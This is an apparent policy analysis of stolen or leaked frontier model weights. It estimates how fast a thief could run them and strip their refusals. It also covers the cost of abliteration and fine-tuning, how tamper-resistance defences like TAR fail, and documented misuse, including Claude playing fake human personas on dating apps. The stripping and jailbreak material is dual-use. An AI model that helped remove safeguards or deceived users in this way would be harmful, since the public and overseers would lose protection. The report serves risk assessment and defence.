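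Subtle mistakes would be harder for a thief to catch. An early version of SGLang's code used a slightly wrong formula. The output looked right, but the model's internal state slowly drifted from the correct values. SGLang's developers could check their work against a correct version, but someone who had stolen an unreleased model would not have one.

Unusual chips add a different delay. Google runs its models largely on TPUs, which it designs itself, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Inference code is harder to move between chips than weights are, because its fastest parts are written for one kind of chip. But even code for the wrong chip would show the network's exact structure, so the thief could avoid most of the guesswork.

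These estimates assume that the thief has a small expert team and has machines ready:

| What the thief has | Likely time to first use |
|---|---|
| A model whose design free software already supports | Hours to 2 days |
| The developer's inference code and the same kind of chips | 1 to 3 days |
| The developer's inference code, but different chips | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Weights only, with a design close to published ones | 1 to 3 weeks |
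| Weights only, with a substantially new design | 1 to 3 months |

Nobody has measured any of these intervals for a stolen frontier model. The volunteers behind the Grok-1 and Qwen3-Next figures worked partly in their spare time, so a paid team could be faster. But the volunteers could work from published code, which a thief might lack.

### From one copy to thousands of tasks

A single loaded copy can process many requests at once, so the number of simultaneous tasks is a better measure of scale than the number of copies. umans.ai tested K3 with long prompts and emptied the servers' caches before each round. One server with eight B300s handled 16 requests at a time and produced 552 tokens a second in total, or about 48 million a day. Two such servers, one processing prompts and the other generating answers, handled 64 requests at a time and produced 1,163 tokens a second in total, with each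 user getting at least 32 a second.

Better tuning could raise these figures. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens a second per GPU, over 30 times what umans.ai got from each chip in its pair, though the workloads differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Some changes that speed up the model for a single user slow it down under load. In vLLM's tests, a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. When umans.ai tried a helper model with eight simultaneous tasks, total output fell by 27% because the servers wasted computation checking wrong guesses. A thief who gets one copy running well still has engineering to do before running thousands of tasks economically.

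The next table estimates how many simultaneous tasks different holders could run on a model of K3's size, based on the umans.ai figures and Sarı's price. Its times start when the software works. The budgets and the state's chip counts are assumptions.

| Holder | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with $1,000 a month | 16 tasks for up to 23 hours | The same 23 hours, spread out | About 11 days of server time in total |
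| Criminal group with $1 million a month | 16 to a few hundred, if machines are free | 500 to 1,000, on 31 servers | About the same, unless its crimes pay for more |
| State with its own data centres | About 1,000, on 256 chips | 10,000, on 2,500 chips | 100,000, on 25,000 chips |

A 10-trillion-parameter model with K3's proportions would need roughly 3.6 times as many chips as K3 for the same work. The criminal group would be running perhaps 140 to 280 tasks after a month. Running ten thousand tasks would take about 9,000 chips, which a large state could still obtain.

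### China's computing limits

China is the state that worries American officials most, and the number of chips it has is disputed. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power and makes about 50 times as much each year. It attributes much of the production gap to export controls, which keep the best chip-making machines and fast memory out of China.

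Chinese companies get around the controls in several ways. According to 80,000 Hours, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of better chips. The biggest channel is renting chips abroad, which American rules allow. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases and used about 300 rented servers there. If each server had eight chips, they had about 2,400 chips, nearly enough for the 10,000 tasks in the table. But renting abroad is risky for a thief, because the stolen weights would sit on someone else's machines in a country that might cooperate with the US government.

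Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the chip export controls have failed and that China is "nanoseconds behind". He wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. 80,000 Hours points out that this would suit his business, and argues that the controls work where governments enforce them. For example, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, yet he too pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

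American export controls evidently haven't kept H100s out of China, but there are too few to go round. Their sale to China has been barred since 2022, yet Shanghai Metals Market publishes a monthly rent for them. The highest price in September was 15.1 yuan per chip-hour, a little over $2, which is no more than Americans pay. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* reports that a leading Chinese AI app was making free users wait a week once they reached their limit, and had not opened subscriptions to new customers.

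How soon China could run a stolen model depends on what it wants the model for. Running one copy, or a few thousand tasks for spying or hacking, needs so few chips that the controls hardly matter. Matching an American company's total use of the same model would need far more chips than the Chinese government could take from its own companies without harming them. The same limits apply more strongly to states with less hardware, and Banerjee gives Russia as an example.

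### What would change the estimate

Evidence that the thief also took the inference code would shorten the estimate most, from weeks or months to a few days if the thief has the right chips. The developer can check the access logs for its code, tokenizer and settings files. A thief who has hired one of the developer's former engineers may also need less guesswork. AI models could speed up the programming. Moonshot says K3 can optimise low-level GPU code. If so, a thief could use a free model to help get the stolen one running.

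The estimate would be longer if the thief took encrypted files without the key, or if no suitable machines were for rent at the time. A developer shouldn't assume that an incomplete copy from an interrupted transfer is useless. qtum made a version of K3 with only 832 of the 896 experts, and that version's errors in predicting text rose by about 2%. Unlike qtum, though, an interrupted thief can't choose which experts to leave out.

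## How long before the safeguards are gone

A copied model loses some of its safeguards immediately, because the developer's filters and account checks run on the developer's own servers. The copy keeps only the refusals trained into its weights.

A thief who stole the filters along with the weights could run the model without them. Some developers of open-weight models publish a filter alongside the model, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says users can trivially disable it. The institute still sees some value in such filters against accidents and unsophisticated users.

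In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is true of filters as soon as the weights are copied, but refusals last until someone removes or gets around them. A developer that relied mainly on filters therefore loses more protection at that point than one that relied on refusals.

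A checkpoint saved before safety training has no refusals to remove. If Numbat were real, it would be this kind of model, since its uploader says it comes from pre-training. But such a checkpoint usually follows instructions poorly. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). Mistral's 7B base model scored 0.31 and the finished version 0.64, mostly because the base model followed instructions less well. LLaMA's users waited 11 days for a version that followed instructions, but a thief today could probably make one in a day or two with public training data.

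### Removal times since 2023

Early studies measured the cost of removing refusals by fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed ten examples and less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals by accident.

The same year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and the model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also mentions similar work by Gade and colleagues on the 13B version, and a method by Yang and colleagues that needed about 100 examples. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov reported in *Badllama 3* that he had removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single GPU, and from the 8B version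 in one minute. Renting such a GPU for half an hour costs a dollar or two.

Since then, removing safeguards has become easier as well as cheaper. People now often use abliteration, which changes the weights directly to remove the model's ability to refuse. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times story, reports that the newspaper's staff used a free program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that this once took a senior data scientist and now takes only a $400 laptop. Such a laptop can hold only a small model, so his remark doesn't apply to the largest ones.

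| Year | Model | Reported time or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service | Under $0.20 | Safety training compromised |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | About 1% of harmful requests refused |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 30 minutes on one GPU | Safety training stripped |
| 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes, ordinary hardware | Answered requests it had refused |

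These figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers used different tests of success. They also leave out failed attempts and the time spent learning the method. Hossain and colleagues allowed for failed attempts by trying up to 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. If each trial took ten minutes, trying all 40 would take under seven hours on one machine.

Researchers tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against tampering. At least one attack succeeded on each model, and every worst-case score was above 0.74. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Base and finished versions of the same model scored similarly. For example, the base version of Qwen3-4B reached 0.89 and the finished version 0.85.

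*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting the distribution of weights misses the real weakness, because customers can also fine-tune many closed models through their developers' services. But those developers can inspect the training data and close the customer's account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that removing the safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

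### Very large models

The evidence so far suggests that size offers little protection, though most of it comes from models far smaller than the largest of 2026. Hossain and colleagues ran a shorter set of tests on two bigger models, using only 64 harmful examples in one attack. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 afterwards, against 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, against 0.81 for its 8B version. Other researchers have removed refusals from Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. In July 2026, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin described experiments in removing refusals from Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters.

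A rule of thumb gives the computation that fine-tuning needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. Training it on 1 million tokens, far more than 64 examples would normally contain, takes about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 26 minutes. In practice the model has to be spread over many chips, which wastes some of their capacity, and training needs more memory than running the model does.

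The cost stays low even under generous assumptions. Suppose each trial takes an hour on four servers with eight B300 chips each, at the $44 an hour per server used earlier. Forty trials would cost about $7,000 and take less than two days. Anyone who can afford to run a model of this size for a month can also afford these trials.

Getting the software to work may take longer than the computing itself. Free fine-tuning programs only work on model designs they support, so a thief who spent weeks getting an unfamiliar design to run may need more time to get it to train. Abliteration avoids training, but the thief still has to understand the network well enough to change the right weights and check the result.

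| What the thief has running | Likely further time until refusals are gone |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint from before safety training | None, but a day or two to teach it to follow instructions |
| A small or medium-sized model of a familiar design | Minutes to hours |
| A very large model of a familiar design | Hours to a few days |
| A very large model of an unpublished design | Days to about two weeks |

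These are estimates for a competent team with enough machines, and the last row is the least certain because nobody has published a comparable test.

The thief can also leave the weights unchanged and look for prompts that get around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and then had the jailbroken model create an assistant with even fewer restrictions. CBS News reports that the whole exercise took a week. The developer can block a successful prompt on a hosted service after learning of it, but the same prompt will keep working on a stolen copy.

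### From release to the first stripped version

The shortest interval on record is 90 minutes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, including the time needed to download the model. This is his claim about his own software, but it is plausible given the newspaper's ten-minute test on another model.

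An altered version of a much larger model took longer to appear, at least from one company. DeepSeek published R1, with 671 billion parameters, on 20 January 2025. On 18 February, 29 days later, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had trained to answer questions about China that the original avoided. Perplexity wanted to remove political censorship rather than refusals of dangerous requests, and it spent part of the time collecting suitable questions. This was a careful commercial project, so the minimum time for altering a model of that size may be shorter than 29 days.

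Stripped versions are now routine and make up 23 of the 33 entries in LibreAGI's catalogue. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024, over 6,000 in May 2026 and more than 8,000 by October. Weidmann says people have used his program to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. These figures count several versions of the same original, so they are a better measure of how popular the practice is than of how many different models people have stripped.

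Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He was generalizing and gave no count, but responders should still assume that a popular model will soon have one. People who can't run a large model themselves may be able to rent an abliterated one. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a modified version of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, through a web browser.

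Removing the safeguards from a leaked closed model would probably take longer than it did for Gemma 4. Weidmann had his program ready, and Google wanted outsiders to be able to use its model. After a leak, volunteers would first have to get the model running, which could take from hours to months depending on its design. If the model resembled a published one, the first version without safeguards could appear the same day as the first working copy.

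### What removal costs in capability

Removing refusals can reduce a model's ability, but a careful attacker can preserve most of it. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. For each of the 21 models, at least one damaging attack stayed within that limit. Perplexity tested its own model, R1 1776, and reported that it reasoned as well as the original.

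Removing safeguards carelessly can make a model much less capable. When the researchers dropped the limit and chose whichever settings produced the most harmful-looking answers, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The damaged model would comply with almost any request but would be much less useful to someone who needed correct answers. The first stripped version of a leaked model may therefore be a poor one, and judging the danger from that version alone would be a mistake.

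A stripped model that loses 10% on a general test could also lose more than that on long tasks. But a thief can keep the original weights and use the stripped model only for requests the original refuses.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Its developers reported that safeguards survived thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples.

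Outside testers get much lower figures. In their review of this research, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the best independently tested resistance at several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure, but it relies on earlier published research rather than an independent measurement. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these defences.

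The number of steps converts easily into time:

duration = number of steps × seconds per step

If each step took two seconds, 300 steps would take ten minutes and 10,000 steps would take about five and a half hours. Even if the developers' claims about the defence held up, it would delay the removal of a small model's safeguards by less than a day.

Hossain and colleagues tested seven of these defences and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. The version of TAR that its developers published helped somewhat, lowering the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would accept that loss in a commercial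 model.

Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did even more damage to the Llama models, cutting their knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. After attack, the models' average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. The remaining four defences made almost no difference on two of the three models tested.

A defence called Booster did much better against a weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect against a customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary business data that accidentally includes a few bad examples. It wouldn't delay a thief, who can use as much harmful data as he likes. Against the strong attack, every tuned defence still left a score of at least 0.82.

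These results come from small models, and nobody has tried the defences at full scale on a frontier model, where they might work better. But for now, a developer whose weights have leaked shouldn't count on such training to hold for more than minutes or hours. The UK AI Security Institute describes the current methods as easy to undo in minutes with a few dozen examples.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

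A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. A thief who removes the model's refusals then gains less, because he still has to teach it the missing material.

The strongest evidence that filtering training data makes safeguards last longer comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

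Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim was too strong, as enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which he and others acknowledged in a 2026 review. According to the review, thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

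The rule of thumb for training computation gives a similar cost. Training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nearly nine hours on one chip at the speed assumed above. At $2.80 an hour, the March 2026 price of an H100, this comes to about $24. For a model with K3's 104 billion parameters per token, the same training would take about 130 chip-hours, or four hours on 32 chips. Full relearning would take longer, since the filtered models resisted it throughout the test, but the computing needed probably wouldn't stop a well-funded thief.

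Finding the right text could take more time than training on it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. A state with its own specialists could probably collect the text quickly, while a criminal without them might not know which sources to trust.

A quicker way around the filtering is also to give the model the missing information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An extra defence stopped this at first, but fine-tuning could remove it. Nobody has yet tested whether a large model that knows nothing about a field can find the right documents as well as one that knows the field. Human experts search better than novices, so filtering may still slow down someone who doesn't already have the documents.

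Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found it ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before release and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Both findings can be true, because a model can stay below the threshold even if the filter is ineffective.

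Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove whole scientific fields from the training data, and poorly for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing requests. They doubt how well it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, since the two need much of the same knowledge. A developer that wants its model to find and fix software flaws can't easily leave out what an attacker would need, so filtering is weak protection against a thief who wants the model for hacking.

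*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the amount of information in a released model can't by itself guarantee a minimum time to recover a capability. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds.

A toy model with one adjustable number shows why. Its output is c × v × x, where x is the input, v is the number that training adjusts, and c is fixed. The output is 2x both when c = 1 and v = 2 and when c = 10 and v = 0.2. But one step of ordinary training changes the output in proportion to c², so the second model's output changes 100 times as much at the same learning rate. A tester couldn't tell the two models apart from their outputs, but would measure very different resistance to retraining.

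The paper concludes that safety pretraining, which builds safe behaviour into the long first stage of training, may add little or no resistance once researchers allow for this effect. This doesn't refute the *Deep Ignorance* result, which came from actual attacks, but it does mean that a model that resists one set of training settings may not resist another. An attacker can keep trying different settings on a leaked model that the developer can no longer change.

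Developers have to filter the data before training a model, so they can't use filtering to respond to a leak. If the developer did filter the data, responders might reasonably assume that a skilled team would need a few extra days to restore the missing knowledge. Someone without the expertise to choose the retraining material would need longer, unless a skilled group posted a retrained version.

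## How long before misuse follows, and how much the leak adds

In March 2023, many people expected the LLaMA leak to lead to misuse quickly. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", which gHacks and other outlets repeated. The Verge also quoted two sceptics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious AI use for a while and that there didn't seem to be any documented cases.

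The two sides were partly talking about different things. Kapoor and Narayanan counted only uses intended to cause harm, which left out websites overrun by AI-written spam. Ladish's warning included spam.

### What investigators found later

WormGPT, the first criminal chatbot to become well known, came to light in July 2023, 133 days after the LLaMA leak. In a test by the security company SlashNext, it wrote a persuasive fraudulent business email, much as Ladish had feared. But its seller said it was based on GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released openly in June 2021, so its maker hadn't needed the leaked weights.

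The best link between the original LLaMA and criminal services comes from *Malla* (2024), in which Lin and colleagues at Indiana University examined 212 malicious chatbots and services they had found by October 2023. Many used hosted models, with prompts that got around the refusals. The researchers also found two uncensored models behind some of the services. One was Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model that hobbyists had fine-tuned from LLaMA. The delay from leak to documented misuse was therefore seven months or less, though the study did not count victims.

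Chinese military researchers took longer, or at least longer to publish. In June 2024, researchers from institutions including two under the People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on a 13B Llama model. Reuters reported it that November. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* points out, the company had no technical way to enforce them. Both the leaked LLaMA and the openly released Llama 2 came in a 13B size, so ChatBIT may not have used the leaked weights.

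Most later cases clearly involve models that developers published on purpose. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on victims' computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, was writing its articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3 running on its own machines.

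| Documented use | Model | Delay | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, July 2023 | GPT-J | 25 months from open release | The seller named the model |
| Malicious chatbots, by October 2023 | Pygmalion-13B, from LLaMA | At most 7 months from the leak | No count of victims |
| ChatBIT, June 2024 | Llama 13B | 15 months from the leak, and 20 to the press report | May be Llama 2 |
| Malware in Ukraine, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | 8 months from open release | The attackers used a hosted copy |
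| CopyCop, September 2025 | Uncensored Llama 3 | 17 months from open release | Use probably began earlier |

None of this is the flood of personalised fraud that Ladish predicted. A case in April 2026 came closer, but it used a closed model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real users, or roughly 94 per user. The studio told its customers that everyone they met was human.

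### Absence of harm and absence of detection

Anthropic could count those messages because they passed through its servers. If the studio had run a leaked model on rented machines, no AI developer would have had a record of the messages. The victims might have complained about the apps, but they couldn't have said which model wrote the messages.

Detecting misuse can depend on luck. In February 2025, OpenAI described a surveillance tool that was meant to collect social media posts about protests in the West for Chinese security services and appeared to run on a Llama model. OpenAI found out because the operators had used ChatGPT to help fix the tool's code. If they had fixed it themselves, the case would probably still be unknown.

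A lack of recorded cases proves little about how many small crimes occurred. If 1,000 scams used the leaked LLaMA, and investigators had a 1-in-1,000 chance of tracing each one to the model, the chance that they would trace none would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

A catastrophe is harder to miss, because hundreds of investigators would look into the cause. So the record is reasonable evidence that LLaMA did not contribute to any disaster, but poor evidence about how much fraud it made easier. It also shows little about what a frontier model of 2026 would do, since LLaMA's largest version was roughly comparable to the best hosted models of 2022. Anthropic now says that a single operator can run hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year ago.

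For the same reasons, the delays in the table are upper limits. They measure the time until someone published a case, and the first misuse may have happened months earlier.

### Open image models and child abuse imagery

Misuse of image models is much better documented, because the harmful output is illegal and specialist organisations search for it. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford University and Thorn, a child-protection charity, reported that realistic AI-made abuse images had been increasing slowly in offender communities since August 2022. At the time of the report, they made up less than 1% of the files shared there.

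The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, began recording AI-made cases on 24 May 2023, nine months after the release. Its figures since then are:

| Period | What the IWF recorded |
|---|---|
| 24 May to 30 June 2023 | 29 reports of suspected AI imagery, 7 of them confirmed |
| One month, September 2023, one dark-web forum | 20,254 AI-made images, of which analysts assessed 11,108 and judged 2,978 criminal |
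| 2023 | 51 confirmed reports |
| 2024 | 245 confirmed reports containing 7,644 images; 13 videos |
| 2025 | 3,440 videos |

The IWF found that offenders on the forum mostly discussed Stable Diffusion, and that they could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. Some fine-tuned models on pictures of real victims to make new images of the same children.

The growth probably reflects more abuse, better tools and more searching, and the IWF can't usually tell which model made a given image. The 2025 videos depended on video generators that didn't exist in 2022. Even so, the dates suggest offenders started within weeks of getting a suitable model. The nine months before the IWF's first figures mostly reflect a delay in counting.

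Someone who makes an illegal image with a model has already committed the crime, whereas a fraudulent email written with a text model harms someone only if the recipient believes it. We should therefore expect the shortest delays between leak and misuse where the model's output is itself the harm.

### EternalBlue as a comparison

Leaked hacking tools show how fast criminals and states can act when a leak gives them something ready to use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a program that broke into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing system. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017.

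Microsoft had fixed the flaw 31 days before publication, but many organisations had not installed the update. On 12 May, 28 days after publication, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after publication. The White House put its damage at more than $10 billion. Western governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

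Before WannaCry, other criminals were already using EternalBlue to make strangers' computers mine cryptocurrency. The security company Proofpoint discovered that they had started by 2 May, and perhaps as early as 24 April. They drew little attention because they demanded nothing from their victims. Symantec later found that a hacking group linked to China had used some of the NSA's other tools from March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them.

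Like EternalBlue, leaked weights can't be recalled, may be used in secret long before the public finds out, and are open to both governments and petty criminals. But EternalBlue was a small, finished exploit for one flaw. It ran on ordinary computers, and its users only had to attach their own malicious program. Large models need expensive machines, and whoever holds the weights must still choose a target and carry out an attack.

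EternalBlue became less useful as people installed the update that blocked it, but no update can protect against everything a leaked model can do. The developer still has the original model, though, and can use it to find and fix the flaws that a thief would use the stolen copy to look for. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the 28 days between EternalBlue's leak and WannaCry may be a reasonable guide to how soon a large attack could follow once the model is running. That interval would be a poor guide to fraud or biological misuse, and WannaCry is famous partly because most leaked tools never lead to an attack on that scale.

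### The marginal-risk argument

All the evidence so far concerns total misuse, but a leak's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess this risk. Analysts start with a specific threat, look at how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then show what the model adds and how hard that addition is to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of open models and found most incomplete. Many showed that a model could write a phishing email or answer a question about pathogens, but not that it was more useful than a search engine or another model. Abuse imagery was one of the few areas where they found good evidence of added risk.

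By this standard, the LLaMA leak added little. Criminals already had GPT-J, and they could use ChatGPT for free if they got past its refusals. Other developers released comparable models within weeks.

Critics object that comparing each leak only with the latest open model misses how small increases in harm accumulate. If each new model makes some kind of attack 10% more damaging than the last, every release looks tolerable compared with the one before it, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as damaging (1.1^10).

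Two equally capable models may also differ in how useful they are to a criminal if one of them is supervised. Anthropic's report describes how researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, tried to collect hacking-related answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, and gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The report mentions no misuse of Fable beyond one distillation case, but it describes spies and extortionists using weaker Claude models extensively. Stolen Fable weights would therefore have added more than a comparison of test scores suggests, since for some purposes nobody outside the company could use the model freely.

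These objections change the comparison in the marginal-risk argument without refuting it. Responders should ask how much more a particular person could do with the leaked copy than they already can with the tools they have and the supervision they are under.

### How long a lead the stolen model gives

Researchers usually put a time on marginal risk by measuring the open-weight lag, which is how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

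A thief doesn't get the whole of that period, because the stolen model may already be some months old and takes time to get working:

remaining lead = open-weight lag − age of the model when taken − time to get it running without refusals

Age is the time since the model's public release, so it is negative for a model stolen before release. The examples below use the earlier estimates of the time to first use and the time to loss of safeguards.

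| Model taken | Time to get it working | Lead if the lag is 4 months | Lead if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day, familiar design | About a week | Nearly 4 months | Nearly 7 months |
| 3 months after release, familiar design | About a week | About 3 weeks | Nearly 4 months |
| On release day, new design | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 3 months before release, new design | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |

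A developer may therefore lose much less when someone steals a three-month-old model than when someone steals an unreleased one. But the lag is an average over test scores, so an open model that matches a closed one on average may still be worse at the task a particular thief cares about. Models also tend to score higher than their abilities warrant on tests that their developers had in mind during training.

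### Harms that fit inside a short lead

Hacking can take far less than four months. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen password-like token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another group, affiliated with the extortion gang ShinyHunters, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. WannaCry and NotPetya would also both have fitted within a four-month lead, with more than six weeks to spare.

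Those criminals used a hosted model, though, so a stolen one would have added only what it could do better or without supervision. It would add the most in finding software flaws that nobody else knows about. Attackers who break in through such a flaw can install other ways back in that remain after the flaw is fixed, so the harm can continue after open models have caught up. However, early access doesn't always lead to an attack, and the outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly mounted none.

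Ordinary fraud is different because it depends on volume. A thief with a better model may write more convincing messages for four months. After that, every other criminal can get the same quality for free, so the leak adds no further harm.

For biological weapons, the laboratory work would probably take longer than the leaked model's four-month lead over open models. The lead can still do harm, because someone can get the model's advice early and use it later. As Nevo points out, a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear. Once open models can give the same advice, the leak adds less for each new user, but anyone who started during the lead is already further along.

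In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts using its models for biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had possible military uses. The company said its cases weren't evidence of an imminent threat.

### Using the stolen model to build the next one

Some thieves would want a stolen model mainly for research. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that stolen weights spare a thief the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train the model.

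A simple calculation shows how long the benefit could last. Suppose a rival starts level with the leader after a theft and then improves at a fraction r of the leader's speed. Its lag after t months is:

lag in months = (1 − r) × t

The rival is six months behind again after one year if r is 0.5, and after five years if r is 0.9. A stolen model that speeds up AI research raises r, so the rival keeps some of the benefit after the model is obsolete.

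Anthropic says Alibaba has already used the hosted version of Claude this way, to help build its training environments and research new model designs. If Alibaba had stolen the weights instead, Anthropic would have had no account to close. But r also depends on chips, because a rival short of them can't test as many of the model's ideas. China's shortage of computing power should keep r well below 1 for a Chinese thief unless better research makes up for the shortage.

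### Distillation as a second route

A rival can also obtain part of a model's capability without taking the weights, by training its own model on the original's answers (distillation). This works better if the rival records the model's reasoning as well.

Toner stressed that distillation can't copy a whole model. It helps with some stages of training and lets a developer shorten or skip others, but the developer still needs its own base model, chips and engineers. Anthropic says its safeguards don't transfer to distilled models, and that in its experiments such models could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the conversations they were trained on contained little about either subject. Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look dangerous, so independent tests would be useful.

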